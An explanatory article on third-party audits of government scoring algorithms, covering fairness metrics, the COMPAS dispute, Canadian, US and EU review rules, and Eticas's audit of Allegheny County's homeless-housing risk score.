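# Third-party technical audits of government algorithms

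## What is a third-party audit of a government algorithm?

Government agencies use algorithms to rank, score and flag people. For example, a housing office ranks homeless applicants by a risk score, a benefits agency uses one to pick claims to investigate, and a judge sees an estimate of a defendant's chance of re-arrest. Many of these tools are predictive risk models, which use past records to estimate how likely a person is to have a given outcome. A wrong score can leave someone without a home or put them under investigation, and the person scored can seldom find the mistake.

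A third-party audit of a government algorithm is an examination of the algorithm, against stated questions or criteria, by people who neither built it nor run it. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes an audit as a comparison between how a system behaves and what someone has said it should do. For example, an agency may have promised that its score identifies the neediest applicants, or a statute may forbid worse treatment of disabled people. The auditors gather evidence on whether the system keeps the promise or complies with the law.

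"Third-party" has no settled meaning. In industrial standards, according to ANSI's *1st 2nd 3rd party audits explained*, a second party is a customer or business partner of the audited organisation, and a third party is an independent certifier or regulator. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the algorithm-auditing trade, classes hired auditors as second-party and reserves "third-party" for people with no contractual tie to the target. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the same distinction and calls the hired outsider "external". Raji and colleagues use the term in nearly the opposite way. They describe a third-party auditor as an ostensibly independent body engaged for the job, and say that unsolicited scrutiny by journalists and non-profits is not conventionally considered an audit.

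Most of this disagreement is about money. The broad definition above separates who examined the algorithm from who paid, and two narrower terms describe the agency's role. A commissioned audit is one that the agency orders, grants access for and usually pays for. An adversarial audit is done without the agency's cooperation, using public records, interviews or test cases.

### Reviews that resemble audits

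Developers and agencies test their own tools. The Justice Gap reported that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions analysed its fraud-detection model in February 2024 and found that it flagged single parents nearly twice as often as other groups. Employees can follow the whole process of building a model, while outside auditors may see only its outputs, according to *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020). However, *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) notes that most AI audits are internal and that not all internal audits become known.

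An impact assessment is a forecast that staff or consultants typically write before a system launches, as Deborah Raji, a researcher on algorithmic accountability, explains in Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal*. A directive described in *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) requires Canadian federal agencies to complete one for automated decision systems. The result of an assessment is open-ended, usually a list of risks in order of priority. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) argues that an audit, by contrast, should end in a determination, such as pass or fail, that others can act on.

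In practice, people use the term "audit" more loosely. When Castillo, Martín Zamorano and colleagues (2020) examined a housing score for Allegheny County, around Pittsburgh, they titled their report *Algorithmic Impact Assessment of the predictive system for risk of homelessness*, but its page headers read "Algorithmic Audit". The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* warns that "audit" in legislation may also mean either a self-assessment or a rigorous independent review.

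A study of effects measures what happened to people because of the tool. This requires comparing them with others, such as similar people the agency served before it adopted the tool. An audit can show that a score ranks people accurately while a study of effects shows that nobody is better off, perhaps because staff ignore the score or there are no flats to give out.

State audit offices meet the basic definition of a third party because they neither build nor run the tools they review. Unlike other third-party auditors, they get their authority from law and need no invitation. Oregon's Audits Division, which has constitutional and statutory powers, reviewed the state's automated benefits system and made three recommendations. The Oregon Secretary of State's *The Oregon Eligibility System Appropriately Determines Eligibility* records that the agency agreed with two and partly agreed with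 the third, although the Secretary of State's press release says it agreed with all three. The Netherlands Court of Audit can also examine certain algorithms, but the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Code and conduct* (2024) notes that such powers have seen little use.

### Who carries out the audits

Specialist firms do much of the commissioned work. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an audit by the Spanish company Eticas of Barcelona Activa, the city's employment service. The audit covered about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies over five years. Eticas also carried out the Allegheny audit, which is the main example in what follows because the audit report, the county's reply and the county's 2026 documents on the updated tool are all public. Anyone can therefore check the findings against the audit's own tables and later events. Another specialist, O'Neil Risk Consulting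 & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), audited HireVue, a private company that sells software for screening job candidates, by reading documentation and interviewing people inside and outside HireVue.

Large accounting firms have moved into the field. *Who Audits the Auditors?* draws on an interview with Michelle Lee, then AI ethics lead at Deloitte UK, and classes her as a second-party auditor. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) groups the "big four" accountancies with the specialist firms as contractors who sell audits as a service.

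The Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit examined how DUO, the agency that pays the country's student grants, chose which students to check for misuse. DUO used a simple set of rules about age, type of education and distance from the parental home. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes how those apparently neutral rules contributed to indirect discrimination.

University researchers often work from data that someone else has obtained. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017), of Carnegie Mellon University, tested COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. The test used records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, which the news organisation ProPublica had published.

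### What auditors can examine

Auditors study the algorithm's data, among other things. In Barcelona, 24% of the records gave no gender and 14.5% no country of origin, which limits what anyone can conclude about either. By comparing the candidates with the city's labour force, Galdón-Clavell also found a gap that a test of the candidates' records alone would have missed. No candidate was aged 55 or over, although that age group makes up 15.6% of the labour force.

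The choice of outcome also matters, because a model can only learn to predict recorded events, and these may be poor stand-ins for what the agency cares about. In work on tools that predict reoffending, for example, *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) defines recidivism as future arrest, but arrests depend on where the police are as well as on what the defendant does. The textbook chapter *Classification* goes further, suggesting that if people cannot agree on an adequate outcome to predict, the right course may be to stop predicting.

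Auditors can also measure accuracy, overall and for each group, as a later section explains. They can also watch how staff use the tool. In Barcelona Activa's seven-stage hiring process, for example, an analyst turns the employer's wishes into keywords, searches a commercial platform called TalentClue and picks a shortlist by hand. Overall, men and women reached the shortlist at about the same rate. In mid-salary jobs, however, women reached it at 0.786 times the rate of the group with the highest rate. American employment guidelines treat a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of adverse impact. The analysts kept no record of their keywords or reasons, and the vendor did not disclose its ranking logic, so nobody could inspect those steps afterwards.

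Legality is a separate matter from accuracy. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague found SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, unlawful under the article of the European Convention on Human Rights that protects private life. Error rates could not have settled that case, and they cannot settle whether a tool should exist. Castillo and colleagues call the second question "desirability". They ask whether a place needs the tool, what the alternatives are, and what harm the tool might do beyond its stated purpose.

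Many audits cover far less than this list. *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes much of the field's work as quantitative and as leaving out the people affected and the setting in which the algorithm is used. Funding can also narrow the scope. The terms of the Barcelona audit limited it to bias and fairness, although a preliminary exercise had marked privacy and governance for follow-up.

Audits are also limited by what auditors receive. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data and used a separate model as the auditor to estimate how far average predictions differed between two groups. More queries and more computing power improved the estimates more than access to the classifiers' inner workings did. Inside access was decisive in another simulation, where the developer sometimes replaced the real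 response with a false one. The 1,650 classifiers had five inputs each, far fewer than the hundreds in a county's model. Still, the result suggests that auditors who trust the agency should negotiate for more data before code, and that auditors who do not trust it need both.

### Error rates, precision and AUC

Suppose a county has a tool that marks people as high or low risk of a hospital stay in the coming year, and plans to offer housing to those marked high risk. Auditors run the tool on old records of 200 people, 100 in group A and 100 in group B. They then look up the outcomes and find that 50 people in group A and 20 in group B did go to the hospital. These numbers are invented.

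| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score, hospital stay | 48 | 16 |
| High score, no stay | 12 | 4 |
| Low score, hospital stay | 2 | 4 |
| Low score, no stay | 38 | 76 |
| False negative rate | 2 of 50 = 4% | 4 of 20 = 20% |
| False positive rate | 12 of 50 = 24% | 4 of 80 = 5% |
| Precision | 48 of 60 = 80% | 16 of 20 = 80% |
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.875 |

The false negative rate is the share of people the tool scored as low risk among those who had the outcome. In group B, the tool missed 4 of the 20 people who went to hospital. The false positive rate is the share of people the tool scored as high risk among those who did not have the outcome. Precision is the share of people who had the outcome among those the tool scored as high risk.

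AUC, for "area under the curve", measures how well a tool ranks people. It is the chance that the tool scores a random person who has the outcome above a random person who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Group B has 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of one person with the outcome and one without. The tool puts 16 × 76 = 1,216 of them in the right order and 4 × 4 = 16 in the wrong order. The other 368 are ties, which count as half. The AUC is therefore (1,216 + 184) ÷ 1,600, or 0.875.

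By AUC the tool works about equally well for both groups, and slightly better for B. Yet a person in group B who is heading for hospital is five times as likely to be missed. An audit that reported only AUC would hide this. (It would also be rash to lean hard on the 20%, since one person more or less moves it by five points.)

Which error matters depends on what a high score leads to. Here it leads to housing, so the false negatives are the people who wrongly go without it, and group B has grounds to complain. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) likewise uses gaps in the false negative rate to measure discrimination when a tool allocates help. If a high score led to a fraud investigation instead, group A would have grounds to complain, because 24% of its innocent members would be investigated, compared with 5% in group B.

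It also matters whether the records date from before the county acted on the scores. The usual measures assume that the prediction does not change the outcome, and *Classification* notes that this assumption often fails once people act on predictions. If the county had already housed the high scorers, the housing would have kept some of them out of hospital, and the auditors would have counted those successes as false positives.

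### Three fairness criteria and why they conflict

Researchers have proposed dozens of statistical tests of fairness between groups. Most are related to one of three tests, which Castillo and colleagues also describe in the Allegheny report.

Independence requires that both groups have the same distribution of scores, regardless of what happened later. In the example, 60% of group A and 20% of group B get a high score, so the tool fails this criterion.

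The tool also fails separation, which requires that each group's scores have the same distribution among people who had the same outcome. If the score is only high or low, this means the groups must have equal false negative rates and equal false positive rates.

Sufficiency requires that a given score carry the same chance of the outcome in both groups. The tool passes because a high score means an 80% chance of a hospital stay in both groups, and a low score means a 5% chance in both (2 of 40 people in group A and 4 of 80 in group B).

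COMPAS set off a public quarrel of just this shape. ProPublica showed that Black defendants who did not reoffend had received high-risk labels nearly twice as often as white ones, a failure of separation. The developer, Northpointe, answered that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Both were right about the numbers, and Chouldechova showed why. In the Broward County data 51% of Black defendants reoffended and 39% of white defendants did, and a gap of that kind ties the measures together:

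FPR = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of the group that has the outcome, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate. With group A's figures (p = 0.5, precision 80%, FNR 4%), the false positive rate is 24%. Suppose a better tool for group B also has a false negative rate of 4% and a precision of 80%. With p = 0.2, its false positive rate is 6%. Raising that to group A's 24% would mean marking about 19 people in group B wrongly alongside the 19 marked correctly, which would lower precision to 50%. People with a high score would then have the outcome 80% of the time in group A but only 50% of the time in group B. Separation and sufficiency cannot both hold unless the tool makes no mistakes or the outcome is equally common in both groups.

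Independence also conflicts with each of them. If 60 people in each group got a high score and scores kept their current meaning, 48 + 2 = 50 people in each group would have to go to hospital, but group B has only 20. Independence conflicts with separation for a different reason. The share of group A with a high score is half its true positive rate (the share of people with the outcome whom the tool catches) plus half its false positive rate; for group B the weights are 0.2 and 0.8. If both groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, their shares can match only when those two rates are equal. The tool would then be as likely to give a high score to someone who stays out of hospital as to someone who goes, which makes it useless.

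Kleinberg and colleagues proved a version of the conflict between separation and sufficiency for scores with any number of levels, and showed that it remains when the criteria need to hold only approximately. The practical importance of this conflict is disputed. Bell and colleagues argue that practitioners seldom want exact equality and may accept differences of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points. Allowing a small margin, they found many models with nearly equal false negative rates, false positive rates and precision across groups, even where the outcome was moderately more common in one group. Such models were easier to find when there was a tight limit on how many people the agency could help.

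The invented county illustrates a possible drawback of that last finding. Suppose it has so few flats that the tool marks only a handful of people, misses 80% of those in need in both groups, and keeps its precision at 80%. The formula then gives false positive rates of 5% and 1.25%, less than four percentage points apart. All three measures are now equal or close to equal between the groups, mainly because the tool marks hardly anyone. The ratio between the two false positive rates is still four to one.

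Passing more tests does not solve this problem. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that no finite checklist of such criteria can certify a model as fair. Each criterion compares an average over one group with the same average over the other, and if the groups' data differ at all, some comparison not on the list will come out unequal. The theorem is a good reason to distrust certificates of fairness, but not much of a reason to give up on testing, because the unequal comparison may be one that nobody has reason to care about.

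Auditors therefore have to choose a criterion and defend the choice, and some criteria are harder for an agency to meet than others. According to *Classification*, ordinary training often produces a model that satisfies sufficiency, at least roughly, so that test is not hard to pass. Independence and separation usually require decision rules that differ by group, as *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) notes. To bring group B's missed cases down to group A's level with its current model, the county would have to openly use group membership and give people in group B a high score on weaker evidence than it requires for people in group A.

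## Who orders these audits, and must the results be published?

An agency may order an audit voluntarily or because a rule requires some kind of review. A court or parliament may also order one, and outsiders may audit a tool without being asked. Whoever starts the audit has the most say over what the auditors examine and whether the findings are published.

| Route | Who sets the scope | Who pays | Who decides on publication |
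|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's own choice | The agency, in its contract with the auditor | The agency | The agency, unless the contract gives the auditor that right |
| Legal duty | The rule sets a minimum and the agency fills in the rest | Usually the agency | The rule, often with exceptions |
| Order from a court or parliament | The court or parliament | The agency or a public audit office, depending on the order | The court, parliament or audit office |
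| Outsider's initiative | The outsider | The outsider and its funders | The outsider |

An agency that commissions an audit before launch can still change the tool, and it can give the auditors data that no outsider would get. But it also writes the contract, so it can limit what the auditors examine. Barcelona's contract, for example, limited Eticas to bias and fairness. Allegheny County published Eticas's report voluntarily, while some commissioned work in Australia stayed unpublished.

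Legislatures often order audits through an audit office. In the United States, for instance, the Government Accountability Office conducts reviews that congressional committees request, pays for them from its own budget and publishes most of its reports.

Lawsuits are a less certain route, because the agency may concede before a judge can order anything. Britain's Home Office used a "streaming" tool to sort visa applications. When campaigners challenged it in court, the Home Office answered that the tool only allocated applications and did not decide them. In August 2020, before the hearing, it promised to stop using the tool and to review it, according to *When is a decision automated*, a legal study of such systems. No court had set the terms of the review or told the Home Office to publish it, and the full details of the algorithm are still unknown.

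Outsiders who audit an algorithm on their own initiative are the most free to choose what they study and publish, but they have the least access. ProPublica chose its own question about COMPAS and published its data, but it had to rely on the records it could obtain.

Legal duties ought to make review less dependent on an agency's goodwill. Canada, the United States and the European Union all have rules that make public bodies, or the suppliers of their software, assess certain algorithms. None of the three requires an outside auditor for a tool that ranks people for housing or benefits. (New York City does require an independent auditor for hiring software, but that law is aimed at employers.)

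### Canada's peer review rule

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to federal systems that make administrative decisions about clients or assessments used in those decisions. Before launching a system, the department completes an online questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Its weighted questions cover the system's design, data and likely effects, and the total score determines the system's impact level. The levels range from 1, for decisions with little or no impact whose effects are brief and reversible, to 4, for decisions whose effects are often permanent.

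Systems at levels 2, 3 and 4 need a peer review, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. Levels 2 and 3 require at least one expert, while level 4 requires at least two, who must produce at least two independent reports. Reviewers normally need five years of relevant work experience in a technical field or a field such as ethics, privacy or public policy.

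The reviewers may be academics, researchers from non-profits, hired vendors, or employees of federal, provincial or municipal government. The guide recommends choosing someone from outside the department, but only as good practice. The directive therefore does not require an auditor from outside government, and a data team from another ministry would qualify. The 2023 version was somewhat stricter at level 4, where government reviewers had to come from the National Research Council, Statistics Canada or the Communications Security Establishment, the country's signals intelligence agency. That version also allowed a department to publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of having the system reviewed. The guide does not mention this option.

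The department chooses the reviewers, arranges the funding and writes the statement of work. Although the rule lets departments hire vendors, the guide lists payment for a review among the possible conflicts of interest. It advises departments to keep the fee fair, document it and, where possible, pay it to the reviewer's institution.

Reviewers begin with the questionnaire, because the level determines which other requirements apply. If they find a discrepancy that calls for a new assessment, they should pause until the department has dealt with it. They then look at data quality, fairness, privacy, security and staff training, among other things. They should have access to the model "where possible", but they need not reproduce its outputs. A reviewer can therefore approve a system's fairness based on the department's own bias tests. The guide suggests allowing one to three months for the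 review.

The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* made publication compulsory from April 25, 2023. The government's internal *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* had recommended the change. The department must now publish the findings on the government's open-data portal before the system goes live. If security, privacy or intellectual property prevents it from publishing the full review, it may publish a plain-language summary instead, but it must justify doing so. The department writes that summary itself, in consultation with the reviewer. It must also prepare a reply to the reviewer's recommendations, but the guide only encourages it to publish the reply.

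The rule depends heavily on the department's first answers. If a department wrongly scores its own system at level 1, no peer reviewer will see the mistake. Departments must publish the assessment at every level, so outsiders can read it, but they would have to know enough about the system to doubt the score.

The timing of the review also limits what it can show. A review before launch can catch a bad design while it is still cheap to fix, but not how staff use the tool or what happens to the people it scores. The directive leaves those matters to the department's own monitoring. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a significant change to a system calls for a new impact assessment to determine whether further requirements apply.

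Enforcement is mostly internal. In the law journal *Lex Electronica*, Mabkhout writes that government directives of this kind are important for guiding officials' discretion but are not truly legally binding. The directive's 2023 text lets the Treasury Board respond to breaches with any measure the Financial Administration Act allows. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) sets out draft changes from November 2024 that dropped the section on consequences.

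When a department uses proprietary software, the government must keep the right to test it for a specific audit or investigation, and to authorise outside parties to do so. This clause could matter more to future auditors than peer review does. It does not require an audit, but it prevents a vendor from later using its licence to block one.

### What a published Canadian review contains

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) has posted a four-page summary of one such review, the *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*. The tool under review sorts applications for a work permit programme run with partner countries. It applies fixed criteria that officers already used and involves no machine learning. If an application looks routine, the tool automatically finds the applicant eligible, but an officer still checks whether the person is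 admissible to Canada and makes the final decision. All other applications go through the old manual process.

The data science team at Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, did the review. They worked from documents that IRCC supplied, including the impact assessment, a description of the rules, an analysis of effects by gender and other traits, and a plan for checking quality after launch. They concluded that the tool was highly accurate, easy to interpret, and thoroughly vetted on legal and ethical grounds, and said they had "no significant concerns" about its use.

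The summary gives no accuracy figure, no error rates for any group and no sign that the reviewers ran the tool on any applications. These omissions matter less than they would for a predictive risk model, because anyone who has the tool's fixed rules can check them against the regulations. But readers still cannot tell what "highly accurate" means or how IRCC measured it.

The reviewers recommended that IRCC name the team responsible for auditing the tool after launch. They also worried about automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output. An officer who knows the tool has already approved someone's eligibility might examine the rest of the file less strictly.

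IRCC published its reply in the same document. It revised its quality plan to define who does what, and said that staff would fully assess a random sample of applications by hand twice a week. It also left the sorting rules out of the officers' manual to discourage officers from relying on the tool. That may work, but officers who do not know the rules will find it harder to notice when a rule has sorted an application wrongly. IRCC identified a further risk that officers might refuse more of the applications the tool had not approved. A weekly statistical report was to track whether applicants had equitable access. The tool went live on November 7, 2023.

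The review led to some specific changes, and both the reviewers' advice and the department's response are public. In IRCC's *Question Period Note*, a briefing for ministers facing questions in parliament, the department described the posting as part of increased efforts at transparency. The posting went little beyond what was already required, since the directive had required publication since April, and systems developed before then had until April 2024 to comply.

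Other reviews of IRCC's tools also came from inside the federal government. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) includes the National Research Council's 2018 review of the triage of overseas visitor visas. IRCC warns that this review does not cover everything in the directive, which took effect a year later. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* for visitors extending their stay comes with a summary by Shared Services Canada, the government's IT provider. All these reviewers meet the basic definition of a third party if they neither built nor run the tool, but they have the same employer as the people they are reviewing.

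IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a parliamentary question, states that nobody has found the department or any employee non-compliant, and that IRCC has published more impact assessments than any other federal body. Both claims may well be true. They show that the department did the paperwork, but they don't show how good the reviews were.

### Independent review in US federal agencies

In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for US federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. It requires agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that could have significant effects when deployed. The memorandum covers only federal agencies, so it does not apply to a county's housing score.

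The ACLU (2025), a civil liberties group, has posted a version of M-25-21 that was released under freedom-of-information law. It requires agencies to set up a process for independent review of high-impact uses "before risk acceptance", meaning before an official signs off on a system's remaining risks. Each agency designs this process itself. The text does not require an outside auditor, so staff from another office in the same agency can do the review.

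Agencies report on each safeguard in a public inventory of their AI uses and must disclose any waivers. Readers can learn from the inventory whether an independent review took place, but the entry need not include the reviewer's findings. Canada's rule has gaps, but it does produce a document that the public can read.

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to put the safeguards in place or stop using the AI. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* draws on agencies' posted inventories and on questions sent to 28 agencies, some of which did not reply. The Department of Veterans Affairs had completed the nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include help with reading breast exams. It had retired four other uses or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor reported full compliance for its only high-impact use,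 a program that removes personal details from documents. NASA's spokesperson said its one high-impact system had proper guardrails, but NASA's inventory showed that the independent review was not complete.

Other agencies reclassified systems from high-impact to not high-impact, which freed those systems from the requirements. The Department of Energy did this with two deployed uses, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records management system. This may not be evasion, since the Energy Department's two were Microsoft's Copilot assistant and a tool for building similar assistants, and neither seems comparable to a benefits decision. But the agency that would have to carry out the review also decides whether the system needs one, much as a Canadian department does when it fills in its questionnaire.

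An agency may also waive a safeguard that would create "an unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. FedScoop found very few waivers in use. One of them, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, waived independent review for a tool that searches documents for lessons from past work, although the Energy Department rated the tool as not high-impact.

The departments of Justice, Health and Human Services, Transportation, Commerce and Homeland Security had not posted updated inventories or answered FedScoop's questions. Homeland Security's silence is the most serious, because its high-impact systems include Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents photograph a person and match the image against a biometric database. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, pointed out that agencies had been working on similar safeguards since March 2024, under the previous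 administration's version of the policy.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers far more public bodies than either of the North American rules, since it applies to both national ministries and city councils. It divides duties between providers, who develop an AI system or have it developed, and deployers, who use it. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including judging who is eligible for essential public benefits and services. A European city that used AI to rank homeless people as Allegheny County does would probably be covered, and if it had built the tool itself, it would be both provider and deployer.

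The provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the EU AI Act's requirements, including those on data, accuracy, documentation and human oversight. Under Article 43 of the Act as adopted in 2024, providers of most Annex III systems do this check themselves, and outside assessment bodies have a role only for biometric systems such as face recognition. The 2026 amending regulation likewise allows outside bodies to assess only the biometric systems in Annex III. If police, immigration or asylum authorities are to use a biometric system, the outside body is a public regulator, not a private auditor. Both laws are on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database.

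Article 27 also requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment must describe who is likely to be affected, what harm might follow, how staff will oversee the system and what the body will do if things go wrong. The body does this assessment itself too. It notifies the regulator of the results, and Article 49 requires it to register its use of the system in an EU database, with a summary of the findings. Most of that database is open to the public, but entries on policing, migration and asylum go into a closed section.

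The Act does not require an outside auditor for benefits, housing and most other public services. The agency will carry out the assessment itself and write the summary that the public gets.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date for Annex III systems to December 2, 2027. The stated reasons are that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. The lack of standards affects self-assessment most, because agencies and suppliers have few criteria for checking their own work.

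Many existing tools will have even longer to comply. The provider of a system lawfully in use before the new date does not have to meet the new requirements straight away unless the system's design changes significantly. The 2024 text set August 2, 2030 as the deadline for systems meant for public authorities. An agency could therefore launch a scoring tool in 2027 and run it for about three years before anyone has to assess it under the Act.

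Providers can also conclude that a system listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk. They must document their reasoning, register the system and hand over the assessment if a national authority asks. This allows some outside scrutiny, but only if an authority decides to use its powers. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also obtain documents on high-risk systems. Under the 2026 amendments, they send their requests to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI systems, which must answer without undue delay.

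## How did Eticas audit the Allegheny housing tool?

None of these rules bound Allegheny County when its Department of Human Services hired Eticas to audit a housing score it was about to launch. The county has many more homeless households than places to offer them. *Implementing a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Homeless Services*, a poster by the score's developers and county staff (Kithulgoda, Kulick and colleagues), puts the number of households waiting at around 550 at any time, while about 50 places came free each month. In 2019 the county assessed more than 2,000 eligible households and had about 800 places for them, according to the department's *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2020).

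These places are in longer-term programmes. Permanent supportive housing has no time limit and serves people with a chronic disabling condition. Rapid rehousing helps people find and pay for a home. Bridge or transitional housing provides a temporary home, usually for less than two years. Emergency shelters are separate and don't require a high score.

### The questionnaire that the AHA replaced

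Until August 2020 the county ranked people with the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool), a questionnaire from the consultancy OrgCode. Staff at the Allegheny Link, the county office that homeless people contact for housing, asked the questions by phone or in person, which could take 45 minutes. The questions included whether the person had threatened or tried to harm themselves or anyone else in the past year, and whether they did risky things such as exchanging sex for money, running drugs or sharing needles. Each answer had a fixed weight, and the score was the sum of the weights.

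The county had several complaints about this method, according to *Using Predictive Risk Modeling to Prioritize Services for People Experiencing Homelessness* (2020), the methodology report by the AHA's developer, the Centre for Social Data Analytics at Auckland University of Technology. The vendor had published little about how it chose the weights, and nobody had checked whether the score worked in Allegheny County. The score also depended on what people remembered and were willing to disclose. Many people with a jail record told the interviewer that they had never been in jail. Others disclosed a great deal, scored high enough to join the waiting list and never got a place. The county already had much of the information in its own records.

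The developers tested how well the VI-SPDAT predicted the three harms that the AHA predicts. Its AUC was between 0.57 and 0.59, only a little better than guessing, while the AHA's was between 0.71 and 0.83 on records set aside for testing. Some of that lead is unsurprising, because the developers trained the AHA to predict these harms. Housing could also have kept people with high VI-SPDAT scores out of jail and hospital, so the developers repeated the comparison, excluding people who had received housing. The VI-SPDAT score still had little relation to what happened later.

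### How the AHA calculated a score in 2020

For most people the AHA needs no questionnaire. It uses the county's data warehouse, which links records from the jail, the courts, child welfare, homeless services, public housing and publicly funded health care. From these it estimates how likely three events are in the 12 months after the assessment:

- at least one stay as a mental health inpatient
- four or more visits to an emergency room
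- at least one booking into the county jail

(The developers' methodology report has "more than four" visits, and Castillo and colleagues use both definitions.)

The score therefore does not predict homelessness, although the title of the Eticas report suggests that it does. The developers tried to predict long-term homelessness and gave up. County records show only whether someone used a shelter or met an outreach worker, so a person who sleeps unnoticed in a car looks the same in the data as a person with a home. The developers' best model of long-term homelessness had an AUC of 0.72, and the people it ranked highest were no more likely than others to die within a year. By contrast, people in the top tenth of AHA scores were about 3.6 times as likely to die as everyone else. The developers took this as a sign that the three events are reasonable stand-ins for serious harm.

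An early version also predicted the use of substance abuse services. Castillo and colleagues write that the developers removed this outcome because it made the predictions less accurate. The Centre for Social Data Analytics says instead that the outcome had no clear link with deaths, and that a drug user in treatment may be safer than one who is not.

Eticas audited a version built on 5,550 assessments from January 2016 to March 2017, with 964 predictors for each. One predictor might be the number of months a person spent in jail in the past two years, and another whether they had ever been diagnosed with bipolar disorder. Race was not a predictor. The developers' report of September 2020 gives different totals, 5,531 assessments and 1,106 predictors, so the model that went live may not have been exactly the one Eticas tested.

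Each of the three events has its own model, a lasso logistic regression. The model multiplies each predictor by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability p:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₉₆₄x₉₆₄

Here the x's are the person's values on the predictors and the b's are the weights. With almost a thousand predictors and only a few thousand records, an ordinary regression would pick up many patterns that are there by chance. The lasso reduces this risk by choosing the weights that minimise

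prediction error + λ × (|b₁| + |b₂| + … + |b₉₆₄|)

The number λ sets the penalty for using large weights. A high enough penalty reduces most weights to zero, which removes those predictors from the model. The developers tried 100 values of λ and kept the one with the highest average AUC in repeated tests. In their September 2020 version, the mental health model kept 77 predictors, the jail model 34 and the emergency room model 25.

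The tool next turns the three probabilities into one score. For each event, it sorts people into 20 equal groups by risk. A person in group 20 gets 5 points, groups 18 and 19 get 4, groups 15 to 17 get 3, groups 10 to 14 get 2, groups 5 to 9 get 1, and groups 1 to 4 get none. For example, a hypothetical applicant in group 20 for a mental health stay, group 16 for emergency visits and group 7 for jail would get 5 + 3 + 1 = 9 points out of a possible 15. The tool then ranks all the totals and divides the ranking into ten equal parts, which are the AHA scores from 1 to 10.

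The developers considered a single model that would predict whether a person had any of the three events. They rejected it because emergency visits are the most common of the three and would have dominated the ranking.

A score of 10 means a person is in the riskiest tenth of applicants. In the developers' test records, 67% of people with a 10 went on to have frequent emergency visits, 63% had a mental health stay and 42% had a jail booking.

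### From a score to a place on the list

When someone contacts the Allegheny Link, staff confirm that the person is homeless and eligible for a programme, then generate the score. If the person's file in the data warehouse is less than 90 days old, staff ask a set of questions instead. The developers based this alternative on the VI-SPDAT answers that best predicted the three events, after dropping 39 questions that staff disliked asking or found repetitive. They expected to need it in fewer than 10% of cases. The alternative is less accurate than the main tool, with an AUC between 0.70 and 0.78. If only some of the adults in a family have an older file, staff use both methods and keep the higher score.

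Business rules then determine the person's priority group, based on their score and circumstances. The waiting list for each type of housing has four such groups. For example, the first group for single people seeking permanent housing consists of chronically homeless people in the top tenth of scores who are also veterans, aged 18 to 24, or fleeing domestic violence. Under the federal definition, chronic homelessness means having a disability and having been homeless for at least 12 months, continuously or over several episodes in three years. The county also reserves some units for veterans, young people and victims of domestic violence.

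Published accounts differ on the last step, filling a vacancy. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (DHS) says the vacancy goes to the person or family with the highest score on the list, while the developers say it goes to whoever has waited longest in the highest priority group. A newcomer with a slightly higher score than someone who had waited for months would go first under the county's version, but would have to wait under the developers' version if both were in the same group. *DHS's Response to Eticas' Report* (2020) adds that being chronically homeless or a veteran breaks ties between equal scores.

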